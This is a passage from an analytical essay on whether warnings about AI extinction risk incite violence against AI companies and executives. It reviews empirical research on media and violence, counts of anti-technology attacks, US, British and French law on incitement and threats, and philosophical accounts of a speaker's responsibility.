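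When Lilley and Wheaton added county population to the original analysis, the effect became "statistically indistinguishable from zero", according to The Daily Signal's *Media Hyped ‘Wrong’ Study Linking Trump Rallies To Hate Crimes*. They also applied the original method to Hillary Clinton's rallies and found an even larger increase. Hardly anybody believed that Clinton's speeches were provoking hate crimes, so this result showed that the method was faulty.

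The rallies could still have caused harm even though the 226% figure failed. In *The Trump Effect*, a later version of the research, Feinberg, Branton and Martinez-Ebers looked at reports from before and after the rallies and still concluded that the rallies increased bias incidents. They counted white-supremacist propaganda, antisemitic incidents and extremist behaviour, so "hate crimes" was always a loose description of what they counted.

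University of Pennsylvania researchers separately found 12% more reported assaults in cities that hosted Trump rallies and no discernible change in cities where Clinton appeared, according to WHYY's *Where Trump appeared in 2016, assaults followed, Penn researchers say*. That contrast is harder to explain by population. But some of the assaults may have been fights between supporters and protesters at the rallies, rather than attacks that listeners planned after going home.

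Researchers studying AI warnings could easily repeat the population mistake. The San Francisco Bay Area has many of the leading AI companies, many of the people who campaign against them, and the best-known attack. Because both campaigners and attackers go where the companies are, a map would show warnings and violence in the same places even if the warnings had no effect.

### Who responds to violent talk

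Experiments avoid this problem by deciding at random who receives a message. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), Nathan Kalmoe gave Americans political messages that differed only in whether they contained mildly violent metaphors, such as "fight". The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults. This fits the accusers' view that a message can be harmless to nearly everyone and still affect a few. But Kalmoe measured what people said in a survey minutes later, and nearly all of the participants would never attack anybody.

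Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022) reviewed this kind of research for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. The few experiments that met their standards showed a small average effect from exposure to radicalising media, which could be due to chance, and a slightly larger effect among aggressive people. In observational studies, people who saw more extremist material online also tended to have more extreme attitudes or behaviour, with correlations a little above 0.2. A correlation of 0.2 means that one measure accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Part of this correlation may arise because people who already hold extreme views look for material that agrees with them.

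Comparisons between countries produce more striking results but are harder to interpret. James Piazza (2020), in *Politician hate speech and domestic terrorism*, examined about 150 countries between 2000 and 2017 and found that those whose politicians often used hate speech later had considerably more domestic terrorism. Piazza's explanation is that such speech polarises society, but politicians may also turn to hate speech because a society is already divided. The speakers studied also have power, and their followers may expect protection.

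Other researchers have studied the attackers themselves. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), in *Bombing Alone*, examined 119 lone-actor terrorists and found no single profile. In most cases, other people knew about the attacker's grievance or extreme views beforehand. Altay, Baykal-Gürsoy and Hemmer (2020), in *Behavior Associations in Lone Actor Terrorists*, cite similar findings by Bart Schuurman and colleagues, who studied cases in North America and Europe from 1985 to 2015. They found that 86% of the attackers had communicated ideas related to their attack, 62% had been in contact with radicals or terrorists, and 31% were well-known members of radical or terrorist groups. Many lone attackers therefore had social ties to other extremists, and fewer than the name suggests had only followed distant speakers through the media.

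Altay and colleagues collected their own data on 192 American attackers and found that the most common personal triggers were separating from a partner, losing a job or a place at school or college, and developing a mental or physical illness. Millions of people go through these misfortunes every year. They may explain the timing of an attack better than the choice of target.

Studies that include only attackers can't measure the influence of what the attackers read. Suppose nine in ten anti-AI attackers had read a book about extinction. That would suggest a link if only one in a hundred comparable people had read it, but not if nine in ten had. Researchers need a comparison group of people with similar fears, troubles and reading habits who never hurt anyone. In this dispute, that would mean comparing Daniel Moreno-Gama with the other frightened young men on the same servers.

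### What carries over to warnings about AI

Almost everything that seems to have made RTLM deadly is absent from the AI campaigns. RTLM told its listeners to kill, promised them impunity, and named victims who lived in the same villages. Militias were ready to organise anyone it persuaded. AI campaigners have no government behind them, most of them tell their followers that violence is wrong or useless, and the executives they criticise have bodyguards. It would make no sense to apply the Rwandan figure of 9.9% to attacks on AI companies.

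The German refugee study is a better guide because it involved no government that approved of violence, but it concerned hostility towards a group of people. The researchers also found that Facebook posts about other subjects had no effect on attacks. Similarly, Radio Rwanda had no effect on the genocide, and Coughlin's broadcasts during his milder years had none on the Bund. If such small changes in content can make the effect disappear, evidence about contempt for refugees has little bearing on the effects of a forecast about machines. It is more relevant to the abuse that some campaigners have directed at AI developers, which is also hostility towards a group of people.

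None of the studies tested a message that everybody on Earth will soon die, and such a message could be more dangerous than those they did test. RTLM's claim of self-defence suggests that fear can help to justify killing, and the extinction forecast describes a larger threat than any that RTLM invented. The politer tone of AI warnings does not establish that they are less dangerous than ethnic hatred. The existing research shows at most that mass communication sometimes increases violence, that the size of the effect varies greatly with the content and the setting, and that personal contact often matters more than the broadcast.

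### Fear of the end, or anger about jobs and power

Jordyn Abrams, a terrorism researcher at George Washington University, argues that apocalyptic language might lead to attacks because people who think the end is near become more willing to take risks, and therefore to support or commit extreme acts against whatever threatens them. They may also decide that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. Islamic State used an apocalyptic vision to justify brutality and create urgency. White-supremacist "accelerationists" (unrelated to e/acc) hope to hasten the collapse of the existing system by attacking people and infrastructure. Abrams also cites Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who justified almost twenty years of bombings as a way to save humanity from industrial technology.

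The mechanism is plausible, but Abrams supports it with analogies and measures nothing. Islamic State and the white supremacists also glorified violence and told their followers to commit it, so their record is not evidence of what apocalyptic belief does without such orders. Abrams also mentions a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. If the poll is right, roughly a hundred million adults believe this and almost none of them attack anybody, so the belief alone is not enough to make someone violent. However, religious believers may expect God to bring about the end and save the faithful, whereas someone frightened of AI can blame specific companies and expects no rescue.

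Abrams also cites the Zizians, a small cult-like group on the fringe of the rationalist community with links to six deaths. Abrams says that their leader, Ziz LaSota, came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. But the dead include a landlord and a border patrol agent, and none of the six appears to have been killed for building AI. So although the case shows that people who fear AI can become violent, it doesn't establish that their fear of AI was the cause.

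Other analysts think fear of extinction is only a small part of why people are angry. For *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), The Soufan Center, a nonprofit that studies security threats, collected anti-AI social media posts by hand and by automated search. Much of this material was about the concentration of wealth, lost jobs, electricity bills and officials who don't seem to care. A small but growing number of posts were violent, and some of the most threatening were about local decisions to build data centres. In an earlier briefing, The Soufan Center (2025) reported that calls to destroy data centres before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common themes in these discussions.

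In the *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage describes what the Soufan Center summarises as an "accountability gap". When an AI system contributes to somebody losing a job or a benefit, no single person seems to have made the decision. Veilleux-Lepage argues that this helps create the conditions for violence. As executives improve their security, attackers may turn to easier targets, such as local officials who voted for a data centre. The article offers a theory for others to test and does not estimate how many attacks will happen.

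Social media monitoring is also limited, because most people who post threats don't carry them out. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* advises analysts to look for a specific target, reconnaissance, the ability to attack and movement towards action, since hostile comments alone are not evidence of a plan. A large number of posts about electricity bills doesn't prove that the next attacker will be angry about the bills.

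These explanations lead to different predictions. If fear of extinction drives the violence, attackers should mostly target the leading AI laboratories and the people who run them, and should say they are trying to save humanity. If jobs and local grievances drive it, they should mostly target data centres, power lines and councillors. Of the two attacks in April 2026, the firebombing of Sam Altman's home fits the first explanation and the shooting at Ron Gibson's home fits the second. Both explanations could be true of different people, in which case a campaign for milder language about extinction would at best prevent some of the attacks.

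### How many attacks there have been

There is no reliable count of anti-technology attacks. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026), published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), reports that researchers have yet to build a comprehensive global database of them. Existing databases often put such attacks in other categories, and even Kaczynski is frequently listed as an environmentalist. Lubrano nevertheless describes a quiet rise in anti-technology extremism over fifteen years, with few deaths.

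The recent incidents that Lubrano lists have little in common beyond their targets. On the night of the Indianapolis shooting, an anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical facilities near Bourges in France and cut power to arms factories. A few days earlier, Italian police had detained a man in Rome who was allegedly planning attacks inspired by Kaczynski and ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers. A German group called Vulkangruppe, which had sabotaged Tesla in 2024, burned power cables in Berlin in early 2026 and left thousands without electricity.

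There is a trend if all of these count as anti-AI violence, but very few of the attacks were by people who feared extinction from AI. The attack on Altman's house is the clear case. The European saboteurs belong to an older tradition that wants to dismantle the whole technological system, which it calls a "mega-machine." That idea did not depend on Eliezer Yudkowsky's book. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), also by Abrams, makes a related distinction between extremists whose only aim is to destroy a technology and those who add hostility to technology to another cause.

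*The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that monitors extremism, counts 74 violent attacks and disrupted plots in 2025, covering all kinds of extremism. ISD could connect only 35 of them to an extremist ideology or to a subculture that celebrates violence for its own sake. Of those 35, it linked 16 to that kind of nihilism, six to Islamic State's ideology, and three each to white supremacy and anti-government beliefs. In about half of the 74 cases, ISD found signs of possible online radicalisation or extremism, but the motives were unknown or unclear.

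Even two or three anti-AI attacks in a year would make that motive as prominent in this list as white supremacy. But if investigators can't identify the motive in half of all cases, one wrong guess could double or halve the count of anti-AI attacks. Motives may also be getting harder to identify. *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026*, a report by Byman, Margolis and colleagues from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, finds that the American threat now comes mainly from lone actors and loose networks with "niche or blended ideologies".

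CSIS has been criticised for reading too much into small numbers. In 2025 Daniel Byman and Riley McCabe wrote there that left-wing terrorism in the United States was heading for its most violent year in more than three decades. Jensen and Cooter (2025), in *Correctly Assessing U.S. Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence*, objected that the evidence was five plots and attacks over almost seven months. By the usual 95% standard, five events are compatible with an underlying rate of about two to about twelve over the same period. The same objection would apply to claims of a wave of AI terrorism based on April 2026. McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, published that October, compares the record of anti-AI violence with the history of how earlier terrorist causes emerged. With so few attacks to count, that history may well be more informative than a trend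 line.

Imitation makes short runs of attacks even harder to interpret. Lubrano worries that the attack on Altman could inspire copycats. The Soufan Center found some online support for the attack, though much less than Luigi Mangione received after the UnitedHealthcare killing. If one attack makes the next more likely, attacks will cluster even if the warnings don't change. The calculations at the start of this section assume that attacks are independent, so they understate how often clusters appear without any change in rhetoric.

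### Direct evidence on AI warnings

The nearest thing to a direct test is a 2026 study of American adults that GNET quotes as finding a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence". This helps the accusers, whose argument requires that frightened people be more willing to accept violence. But an association doesn't show that the fear came first. Somebody who has lost a job and distrusts every institution might both fear technology and approve of political violence without having heard of superintelligence. Technological fear is also much broader than fear of extinction. And people can say in a survey that violence is sometimes justified without intending to commit any.

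Nobody has measured whether warnings about AI lead people to violence. An experiment could measure part of this link by randomly assigning people to read an extinction forecast, the same forecast with a plea for a treaty, an accusation that AI executives are murderers, or an article about something else, and then asking what they thought of attacks on AI companies. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations, about the size that Wolfowicz and colleagues found for radicalising media, researchers would need roughly 2,450 people in each group. Detecting an effect confined to a small aggressive minority would take many more. Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure approval of violence, and far too few people go on to prepare an attack for any survey to capture them.

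## Whether AI doom rhetoric is incitement in law

In the United States, proving that an AI campaigner's warnings made violence more likely would not be enough to convict the campaigner. The First Amendment protects speech from criminal punishment, and from most lawsuits, unless it falls within a few narrow exceptions. The relevant exceptions are incitement and true threats. Forecasting human extinction or calling for a treaty is clearly neither, and calling an executive a murderer usually isn't either. A published list of named people is the hardest to judge, because its legal meaning can depend on what happened to the people on earlier lists.

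### What counts as incitement

The test comes from the Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television reporter to a rally where hooded men, some armed, burned a cross. He told the camera that if the President, Congress and the Supreme Court went on suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". Ohio sentenced him to between one and ten years in prison for advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only when the advocacy is directed to "inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce such action.

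A prosecutor therefore has to prove intent, imminence and likelihood. *Brandenburg* overruled *Whitney v. California* (1927), in which the Court had let states ban the advocacy of violence simply because it was dangerous. An accuser who wants to outlaw warnings about AI on the grounds that somebody will eventually act on them is asking for a broader ban than *Whitney* allowed, since the defendants in such cases had at least been accused of advocating violence.

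*Hess v. Indiana* (1973) shows how strictly the Court reads "imminent". Police were clearing antiwar demonstrators off a street at Indiana University when Gregory Hess, one of the demonstrators, said loudly, "We'll take the fucking street later", or possibly "again". Indiana convicted him of disorderly conduct. The Court reversed the conviction because Hess had addressed nobody in particular and had at worst advocated illegal action "at some indefinite future time".

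The speaker in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) used much more violent language. Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants in 1966. Watchers stood outside the shops and noted the names of black customers, which organisers read out at church meetings and printed in a local paper. Charles Evers, the NAACP's field secretary, warned people that if they were caught in a racist store, "we're gonna break your damn neck". Some boycott breakers suffered violence, including birdshot fired at their houses. The merchants sued for their lost business and won in Mississippi, but the Supreme Court threw out the award. The violence of 1966 had come weeks or months after Evers first spoke of breaking necks, and nothing apart from the speeches showed that he had authorised it.

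*Ford v. Mckesson* (2026) was decided by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In his dissent, Judge Don Willett finds three grounds in *Claiborne* for holding protest leaders liable: their own unlawful acts, specific acts by others that they authorise, direct or ratify, and incitement. Belonging to the same group as an attacker is not enough. Garry Tan claimed that Daniel Moreno-Gama held "six community roles" within PauseAI. His having such roles would not make PauseAI legally responsible for the attack on Sam Altman's home, even if the roles had been important.

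An extinction forecast meets no part of the *Brandenburg* test, because it urges no crime, let alone an immediate one. The test also excludes most of what people mean by stochastic terrorism, because a large audience and enough time can make violence likely without making it imminent. In the earlier example of a message with ten million listeners, an extra attack was 92% likely within five years but unlikely on any particular day. Recklessness, which G2Geek included in a later definition of stochastic terrorism, is not enough for incitement either. The speaker must want the crime or know that the words will cause it.

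Incitement can still happen online. Suppose a campaigner hosts a live audio chat, and a listener says he is outside an AI executive's house with a petrol bomb. If the host tells him to throw it now, and means it, a prosecutor could prove all three elements.

### What counts as a true threat

The law on threats protects people from fear as well as violence, so a prosecutor doesn't have to show that an attack was imminent or that the speaker planned to carry one out. But the words must convey a serious intent to commit unlawful violence, and exaggeration doesn't count. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), an 18-year-old told a rally that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Lyndon Johnson. The audience laughed, and the Supreme Court treated the remark as a crude way of opposing the President.

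The Court changed the test in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of unwanted Facebook messages to the singer Coles Whalen, and Colorado had convicted him of stalking without having to prove that he knew how threatening they were. Middle Tennessee State University's article *Counterman v. Colorado* quotes the new standard, recklessness, which requires that a speaker "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would take the messages as threatening violence. The UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* explains that the Court accepted that this would make some real threats harder to prosecute, to avoid deterring lawful speech.

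A court must now decide whether the words amount to a threat and whether the speaker was aware of the risk that they would sound like one. A forecast of extinction is not a threat. The judges in a well-known abortion case gave the example of a doctor who tells a patient, "You have cancer and will die within six months." The patient may be terrified, but the doctor isn't threatening to kill anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky is likewise predicting what other people's machines would do.

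The magazine article that called for airstrikes on rogue data centres proposed violence, but as a policy for governments, and its writer had no means of carrying it out. Guido Reichstadter's remark about a bullet for AI developers is harder to defend morally, but it would probably be protected under both tests because it was conditional, named no victim and did not say that Reichstadter or anyone else would shoot. Callers said that Sam Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". If Kirchner said this seriously and was aware of how it would sound, it was a true threat.

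### The wanted posters and the Nuremberg Files

The closest American precedent for a list of AI executives is *Planned Parenthood of the Columbia/Willamette, Inc. v. American Coalition of Life Activists*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2002. That court hears federal appeals from California and other western states, so its decisions matter directly to protests against companies in San Francisco.

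In March 1993 an anti-abortion activist shot dead David Gunn, a doctor in Pensacola, Florida, whose name, photograph and address had appeared on a "WANTED" poster. That August someone killed George Patterson, another doctor who had been on a poster. In July 1994 Paul Hill murdered a third, John Britton, after helping to prepare a poster about him.

Many anti-abortion activists condemned the killings. Others, who would not rule out force, founded the American Coalition of Life Activists. In January 1995 it released a "GUILTY" poster, the "Deadly Dozen", which named thirteen doctors and gave home addresses for some. The poster offered $5,000 for information leading to their arrest, conviction and loss of licence. The next day the FBI offered the doctors protection and advised them to wear bulletproof vests. In August the group issued a similar poster about Robert Crist, a doctor in the St.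 Louis area. It then helped to compile the "Nuremberg Files", a website that listed about 200 people as abortionists. The site showed the names of working doctors in black and wounded doctors in grey, and crossed out the names of dead ones.

None of this contained an explicit threat. The Files expressed hope for trials in "PERFECTLY LEGAL COURTS", and readers of the Crist poster were asked to write, leaflet or picket. Four doctors and two clinics still sued under a federal law against threats of force meant to intimidate abortion providers. A jury awarded them compensation and more than $100 million in punitive damages. The Ninth Circuit later cut the punitive damages to about $4.7 million.

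The activists won their first appeal. Judge Alex Kozinski, quoted in the Guttmacher Institute's *Appeals Court Rules For Antiabortion Site*, held that political speech cannot be punished merely because it makes it "more likely that someone will be harmed" one day by an unrelated third party. The speech he held lawful is close to what is now called stochastic terrorism. But the Ninth Circuit (2001) agreed to rehear the case before eleven judges and barred lower courts from citing Kozinski's opinion as precedent. In 2002 the activists lost by six votes to five. The Los Angeles Times' *Abortion Foes Are Ruled a Threat* noted that the dissenters included some of the court's most liberal judges and some of its more conservative ones.

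Judge Pamela Rymer, writing for the majority, based the decision on a pattern. Three times, a poster had appeared and the doctor on it had then died, so by 1995 the format itself had become a death threat to people who performed abortions, whatever the words on the poster. Rymer compared it to a case in which an activist had parked two Ryder rental trucks at an abortion clinic. A Ryder truck had carried the Oklahoma City bomb, and everybody involved understood the message. The coalition's leaders also knew the posters were frightening. One of them, Andrew Burnett, testified, "if I was an abortionist, I would be afraid."

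In a narrow ruling, the majority said the coalition would have won if it had "merely endorsed or encouraged" other people's violence. Calling abortion providers killers who deserved to die was lawful, and so was one defendant's book justifying attacks. The Nuremberg Files were also lawful, except for the listing of the doctors who sued, whom the posters had already targeted. The case therefore offers little support for punishing speech that only raises the general risk of an attack.

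Kozinski argued in dissent that a threat must warn of violence that the speaker or the speaker's associates will commit. Telling a visitor that people who walk through a certain neighbourhood at night get mugged is not a threat unless the speaker is with the muggers. Paul Hill was the only poster-maker known to have killed a doctor he had helped put on a poster, and he was not a defendant. Elizabeth Newhall, one of the doctors, testified that she feared "all the John Salvis in the world". Salvi had killed two clinic workers and had no known part in the posters. Kozinski also asked why Evers could say "we're gonna break your damn neck" and win, when these defendants had never called for violence.

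Judge Stephen Reinhardt objected that the majority gave public political speech no more protection than a private threat. Judge Marsha Berzon compared the case to libel, where courts protect some false statements so that people aren't too afraid to make true ones. She thought speech that was plainly political on its face needed similar extra protection.

Kozinski has the better argument about who was likely to do the shooting. The majority can reply that the doctors had some reason to fear the coalition itself, since several of its leaders had signed a petition supporting Hill. The signatures make that fear reasonable, but they aren't strong evidence that the coalition meant to kill anyone.

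### Whether the ruling survives *Counterman*

Part of the Ninth Circuit's ruling on the posters does not survive *Counterman*. The trial judge had told the jury to ask whether a reasonable person would foresee that the doctors would take the posters as a threat. The Ninth Circuit approved that instruction and added that a defendant needed only to communicate the threat knowingly or intentionally. After *Counterman*, a jury must also find that the defendant was aware of the risk that the statement would seem threatening.

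The result would probably be the same with a corrected instruction. The statute already required an intent to intimidate, and the trial judge separately found that each defendant had specifically intended to threaten the doctors, which is a more culpable state of mind than recklessness.

*Counterman* doesn't resolve Kozinski's main objection, because the defendant wrote the frightening messages himself and nobody asked whether he spoke for unknown third parties. In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the Supreme Court described a true threat as a serious expression of "an intent to commit an act of unlawful violence". This wording somewhat supports Kozinski, but it leaves open whether the speaker must be the one who will commit the act.

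### A list of AI executives

Suppose a campaigner published a page headed "GUILTY" with the names, photographs and office addresses of ten AI executives, all from public sources. The page would be menacing but probably lawful, because there is no record of AI executives appearing on such pages and then being attacked one after another. If several of the executives were then attacked, and the campaigner published a new page in the same format knowing it would terrify those named, a California court could well treat the new page as a threat.

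Police say they found a list of names and addresses on Moreno-Gama. If somebody posted that list and crossed out each person who had been attacked, it would be much more like the Nuremberg Files than anything the main campaign groups have published.

California also has a law aimed at this problem. Section 653.2 of its Penal Code makes it a crime to publish someone's personal details online to frighten them and bring about imminent harassment or injury by a third party, if the publication is likely to lead to such harassment or injury. The imminence requirement, borrowed from incitement law, would exclude many lists that stay online for years.

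### Suing the speaker

An injured executive could sue without waiting for a prosecutor and would need less proof than in a criminal case. But the First Amendment limits civil damages too. In *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1981), a California appeals court rejected a negligence claim by a girl whose attackers had allegedly copied a scene from a television film. The film had not urged anyone to commit the crime, and the court held that negligence without incitement was not enough for liability. A lawsuit blaming a book such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a firebombing would also have to show that the book incited it.

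Instructions for committing crimes receive less protection. Paladin Press published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and in 1993 a man who had bought it followed many of its instructions when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the son's nurse. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the federal appeals court for Maryland and neighbouring states allowed the victims' families to sue the publisher for aiding and abetting murder. Paladin had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. The court said a jury could also have inferred this from other evidence, including the book itself. Paladin later settled and withdrew the book.

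*Rice* would be relevant if a campaigner published a guide to disabling a data centre's power supply and meant readers to use it. The danger would not need to be imminent, because the publisher would be helping with a crime rather than arguing for one. Explaining why advanced AI might kill everyone gives an attacker no such practical help.

A lawsuit against the Black Lives Matter activist DeRay Mckesson poses a bigger risk to people who organise protests. In July 2016, at a demonstration in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, someone threw a rock or piece of concrete into the face of a police officer, John Ford. Ford lost teeth and suffered a concussion and lasting damage to his vision. Nobody identified the thrower. Ford sued Mckesson, arguing that he had negligently led protesters onto a highway when a violent clash with the police was foreseeable.

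The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2020 to find out whether Louisiana law allowed such a claim, and Louisiana's highest court said that it did. A federal trial judge dismissed the claim in 2024, finding no evidence that Mckesson had led the protest or caused the injury. In March 2026, the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision two to one in *Ford v. Mckesson* and sent the claim to a jury. The majority held that *Counterman* was about criminal threats and did not affect this claim. It added that a jury could in any case find that Mckesson intended disorder, because blocking a road is disorder.

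In July 2026 the full court refused by ten votes to six to rehear the case. Willett wrote in dissent that "Intent to obstruct traffic is not intent to shatter an officer's jaw." He also pointed out the oddity that an organiser who tells people to block a road peacefully can now owe damages for a stranger's violence on proof of negligence alone, while a speaker who openly advocates violence is liable only if the stricter *Brandenburg* test is met. Willett's reading fits *Claiborne* better, because Evers had led a campaign and used violent language but still did not have to pay for violence he had not authorised. On 20 November the ACLU (2026), which represents Mckesson, asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

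If the ruling stands, it will matter more to people who lead blockades than to people who write books. If a campaigner directs a crowd to block the road to a data centre in Louisiana and an unknown person injures a guard, the campaigner might have to defend a lawsuit for years, even after begging everybody to stay peaceful. An author who predicts extinction has not directed anyone to break the law, so even the majority's reasoning would be hard to extend to that author. The decision also doesn't bind courts in San Francisco, where Stop AI held its blockades.

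### How the tests apply to AI campaigners

Courts consider a statement's full context, so the same words can be lawful in a book and criminal outside someone's front door. The table assumes that a campaigner makes each statement publicly in the United States and does not call for private violence.

| Statement | Incitement | True threat | A fact that could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Superhuman AI will probably kill everyone" | No, it urges no crime | No, it warns of harm by others | The speaker tells a crowd outside a laboratory to burn it down now, before the machine is finished |
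| "Governments should enforce a ban, by airstrike if necessary" | No, it asks states to adopt a policy | No, the speaker controls no armed force | The speaker asks supporters to carry out the attack themselves that night |
| "These executives are murderers" | No, it is an accusation and not a call to act | No, it expresses no intent to hurt them | The speaker sends it to an executive with a hint that revenge is coming |
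| A list of named executives, from public sources | No, unless it urges an immediate attack | Usually not, but the history of similar lists matters | Attacks have followed earlier lists, and the publisher knows that a new one will be taken as a threat |

Calling an executive a murderer could also lead to a defamation claim. The executive would first have to persuade the court that listeners took "murderer" as a statement of fact. If the speaker had just explained that the supposed victims were everyone who might die in the future, most listeners would understand it as an extreme opinion about building AI. A well-known executive would also have to prove that the speaker knew the accusation was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

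A private request can be a crime even if the same request made in public would be lawful. Someone who privately asks a particular follower to kill a particular executive next month has committed solicitation, a separate offence from incitement that does not require the killing to be imminent. Partly for this reason, private messages could matter more to a prosecutor than anything in a campaigner's books.

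### Britain and France

Prosecutors have to prove much less in Britain. Section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to publish a statement that a reasonable person would understand as directly or indirectly encouraging terrorism. Indirect encouragement includes glorifying terrorism in a way that leads people to infer that they should copy it. The publisher must intend to encourage people or be reckless about whether the statement will do so. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone acted on the statement or that an attack was imminent. The maximum sentence is fifteen years.

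Britain also defines terrorism broadly, to include serious violence or serious damage to property meant to influence a government or intimidate part of the public for a political or ideological cause. A firebombing intended to frighten AI companies into stopping their work could qualify. A social media post that called the attacker a hero and said the movement needed more people like him would probably be lawful in the United States, but could be a crime in Britain.

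An extinction forecast would ordinarily still be lawful in Britain, because a reasonable reader would not take it as encouragement to attack anyone. Calling executives murderers would ordinarily be lawful too, although it would look worse next to praise for an attack. A remark that shooting AI developers would be a reasonable precaution is much riskier. The author could not rely on having named no victim or date, and a jury would have to decide whether readers would take the remark as encouragement and whether the author had recklessly ignored that danger. Prosecutors in England and Wales need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions to bring such a case, which gives speakers some protection but leaves much to official discretion.

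French law goes further in one respect, because prosecutors don't have to show that the audience would infer it should copy the attacker. Article 421-2-5 of the criminal code punishes anyone who directly provokes terrorism or publicly condones it, with up to seven years in prison if the offence takes place online. In 2016 Jean-Marc Rouillan, a former member of the militant group Action Directe, said in a radio interview that the gunmen who had attacked Paris the year before were courageous, though he rejected their ideas. French courts sentenced him to eighteen months in prison, ten of them suspended. In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that France could punish him but found the prison sentence disproportionate.

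Somebody who posted that the attack on Altman's home was brave might therefore be guilty of a crime in Lyon, if a court classed the attack as terrorism, but not in San Francisco. The post's effect on readers and its author's reasons for writing it would be the same in both places, so the difference in verdicts could not show whether the post had led to violence or whether its author deserved blame.

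## Whether speakers are to blame for what their audience does

Plenty of lawful speech is morally wrong, so an AI campaigner who has broken no law might still share the blame for a firebombing. Philosophers debated such cases long before anyone worried about AI, and their usual example is about the price of bread.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that anyone should be free to print in a newspaper the opinion that "corn-dealers are starvers of the poor". But he thinks the state may punish someone who voices the same opinion to an excited mob outside a corn-dealer's house, or hands it round that mob on a placard. The mob is already angry, has its target in front of it and won't stop to hear the other side.

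This example helps the campaigners more than one might expect, because Mill would protect the printed claim that a trade starves the poor, which is nearly as harsh as calling AI executives murderers. However, he was mainly discussing what the state may punish. He also thought that ordinary disapproval could properly restrain harmful acts, so an author may still deserve criticism even if the state should not punish them.

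Phones have blurred Mill's distinction between publishing an opinion in a newspaper and voicing it to a mob, since a man standing outside an executive's house can read a post written for millions. Still, prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama planned the attack on Sam Altman's home for weeks. If so, he had time to reflect, unlike Mill's mob, though that time is less useful to someone whose views nobody is challenging.

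### A free choice between the words and the harm

The simplest defence of a speaker is that somebody else chose to commit the crime. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account of this defence in a 1959 book, and Honoré later restated it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. When a person deliberately brings about a harm, people normally attribute it to that person rather than to someone whose earlier act made it possible. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add that this applies even if the harm would not have happened without the earlier act. In Honoré's example, a doctor fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive and the resulting child grows up to murder somebody, but nobody would hold the doctor responsible.

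Honoré also argues that without such a rule, a student's exam success would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctor who made it possible, and people would lose the sense that their achievements and failures are their own. On this view, the man who threw the bottle is the one responsible for the firebombing.

The exam example is awkward for PauseAI, which argues that peaceful movements keep frightened people away from violence. If PauseAI deserves some credit for what its members freely choose to do, it is hard to see why it could never deserve blame. PauseAI can reply that it asked for petitions and never for a firebombing. That is a good reply, but it depends on what PauseAI said rather than on the attacker's free choice.

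Bertram (2005), in *Jimmy Doyle on human agency*, describes a more extreme version of the defence, which the philosopher Jimmy Doyle made about the London bombings of July 2005. Doyle held that one person's action can never be among the causes of another's, because the cause of an action is the person who performs it. This would mean that no campaigner has ever caused a politician to vote for a law. It is also difficult to reconcile with the finding that better reception of a radio station that promoted genocide increased killing in Rwanda.

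Honoré takes a much more limited position, noting that the law often holds people responsible for advising, encouraging or helping others to do harm, even where it would be odd to say they caused it. One person's blame also need not reduce another's. A gang leader who orders a murder is no less guilty because the gunman is fully guilty too.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg criticised Hart and Honoré's rule in a 1966 essay, "Causing Voluntary Actions". He argued that the more predictable a person's act is, the less it separates an earlier speaker from the result, even if the act is voluntary. For example, someone who tells a jealous, armed husband where his wife's lover is hiding could reasonably expect violence.

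This is harder to apply to a mass audience, where any particular listener is very unlikely to attack but the chance that somebody will may be quite high. Accusers are considering the whole audience and defenders a single listener, so both may have the odds right. Choosing between them requires deciding what the speaker owed to the people at risk.

### Whether speakers have a duty not to endanger people

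Jeffrey Howard, a political theorist at University College London, defends a duty not to foreseeably lead others to do wrong in *Dangerous Speech* (Howard, 2019). His shorter article, *Should we ban dangerous speech?* (Howard, 2018), begins with Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a black church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. Roof's manifesto pointed to the influence of a white-supremacist website that documented crimes by black Americans against white Americans. Howard admits that it is difficult to be sure what first inspired Roof. But he concludes that "in the absence of a compelling reason", people owe it to the innocent not to say things that risk inspiring others to harm them.

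The exception for compelling reasons doesn't cover the website, which had no good reason to teach its readers to fear black people. But a real danger of human extinction would be as compelling a reason to speak as anyone could have. An accuser who relies on Howard therefore has to show that the campaigners' reason isn't good enough, which means arguing about the evidence for the forecast.

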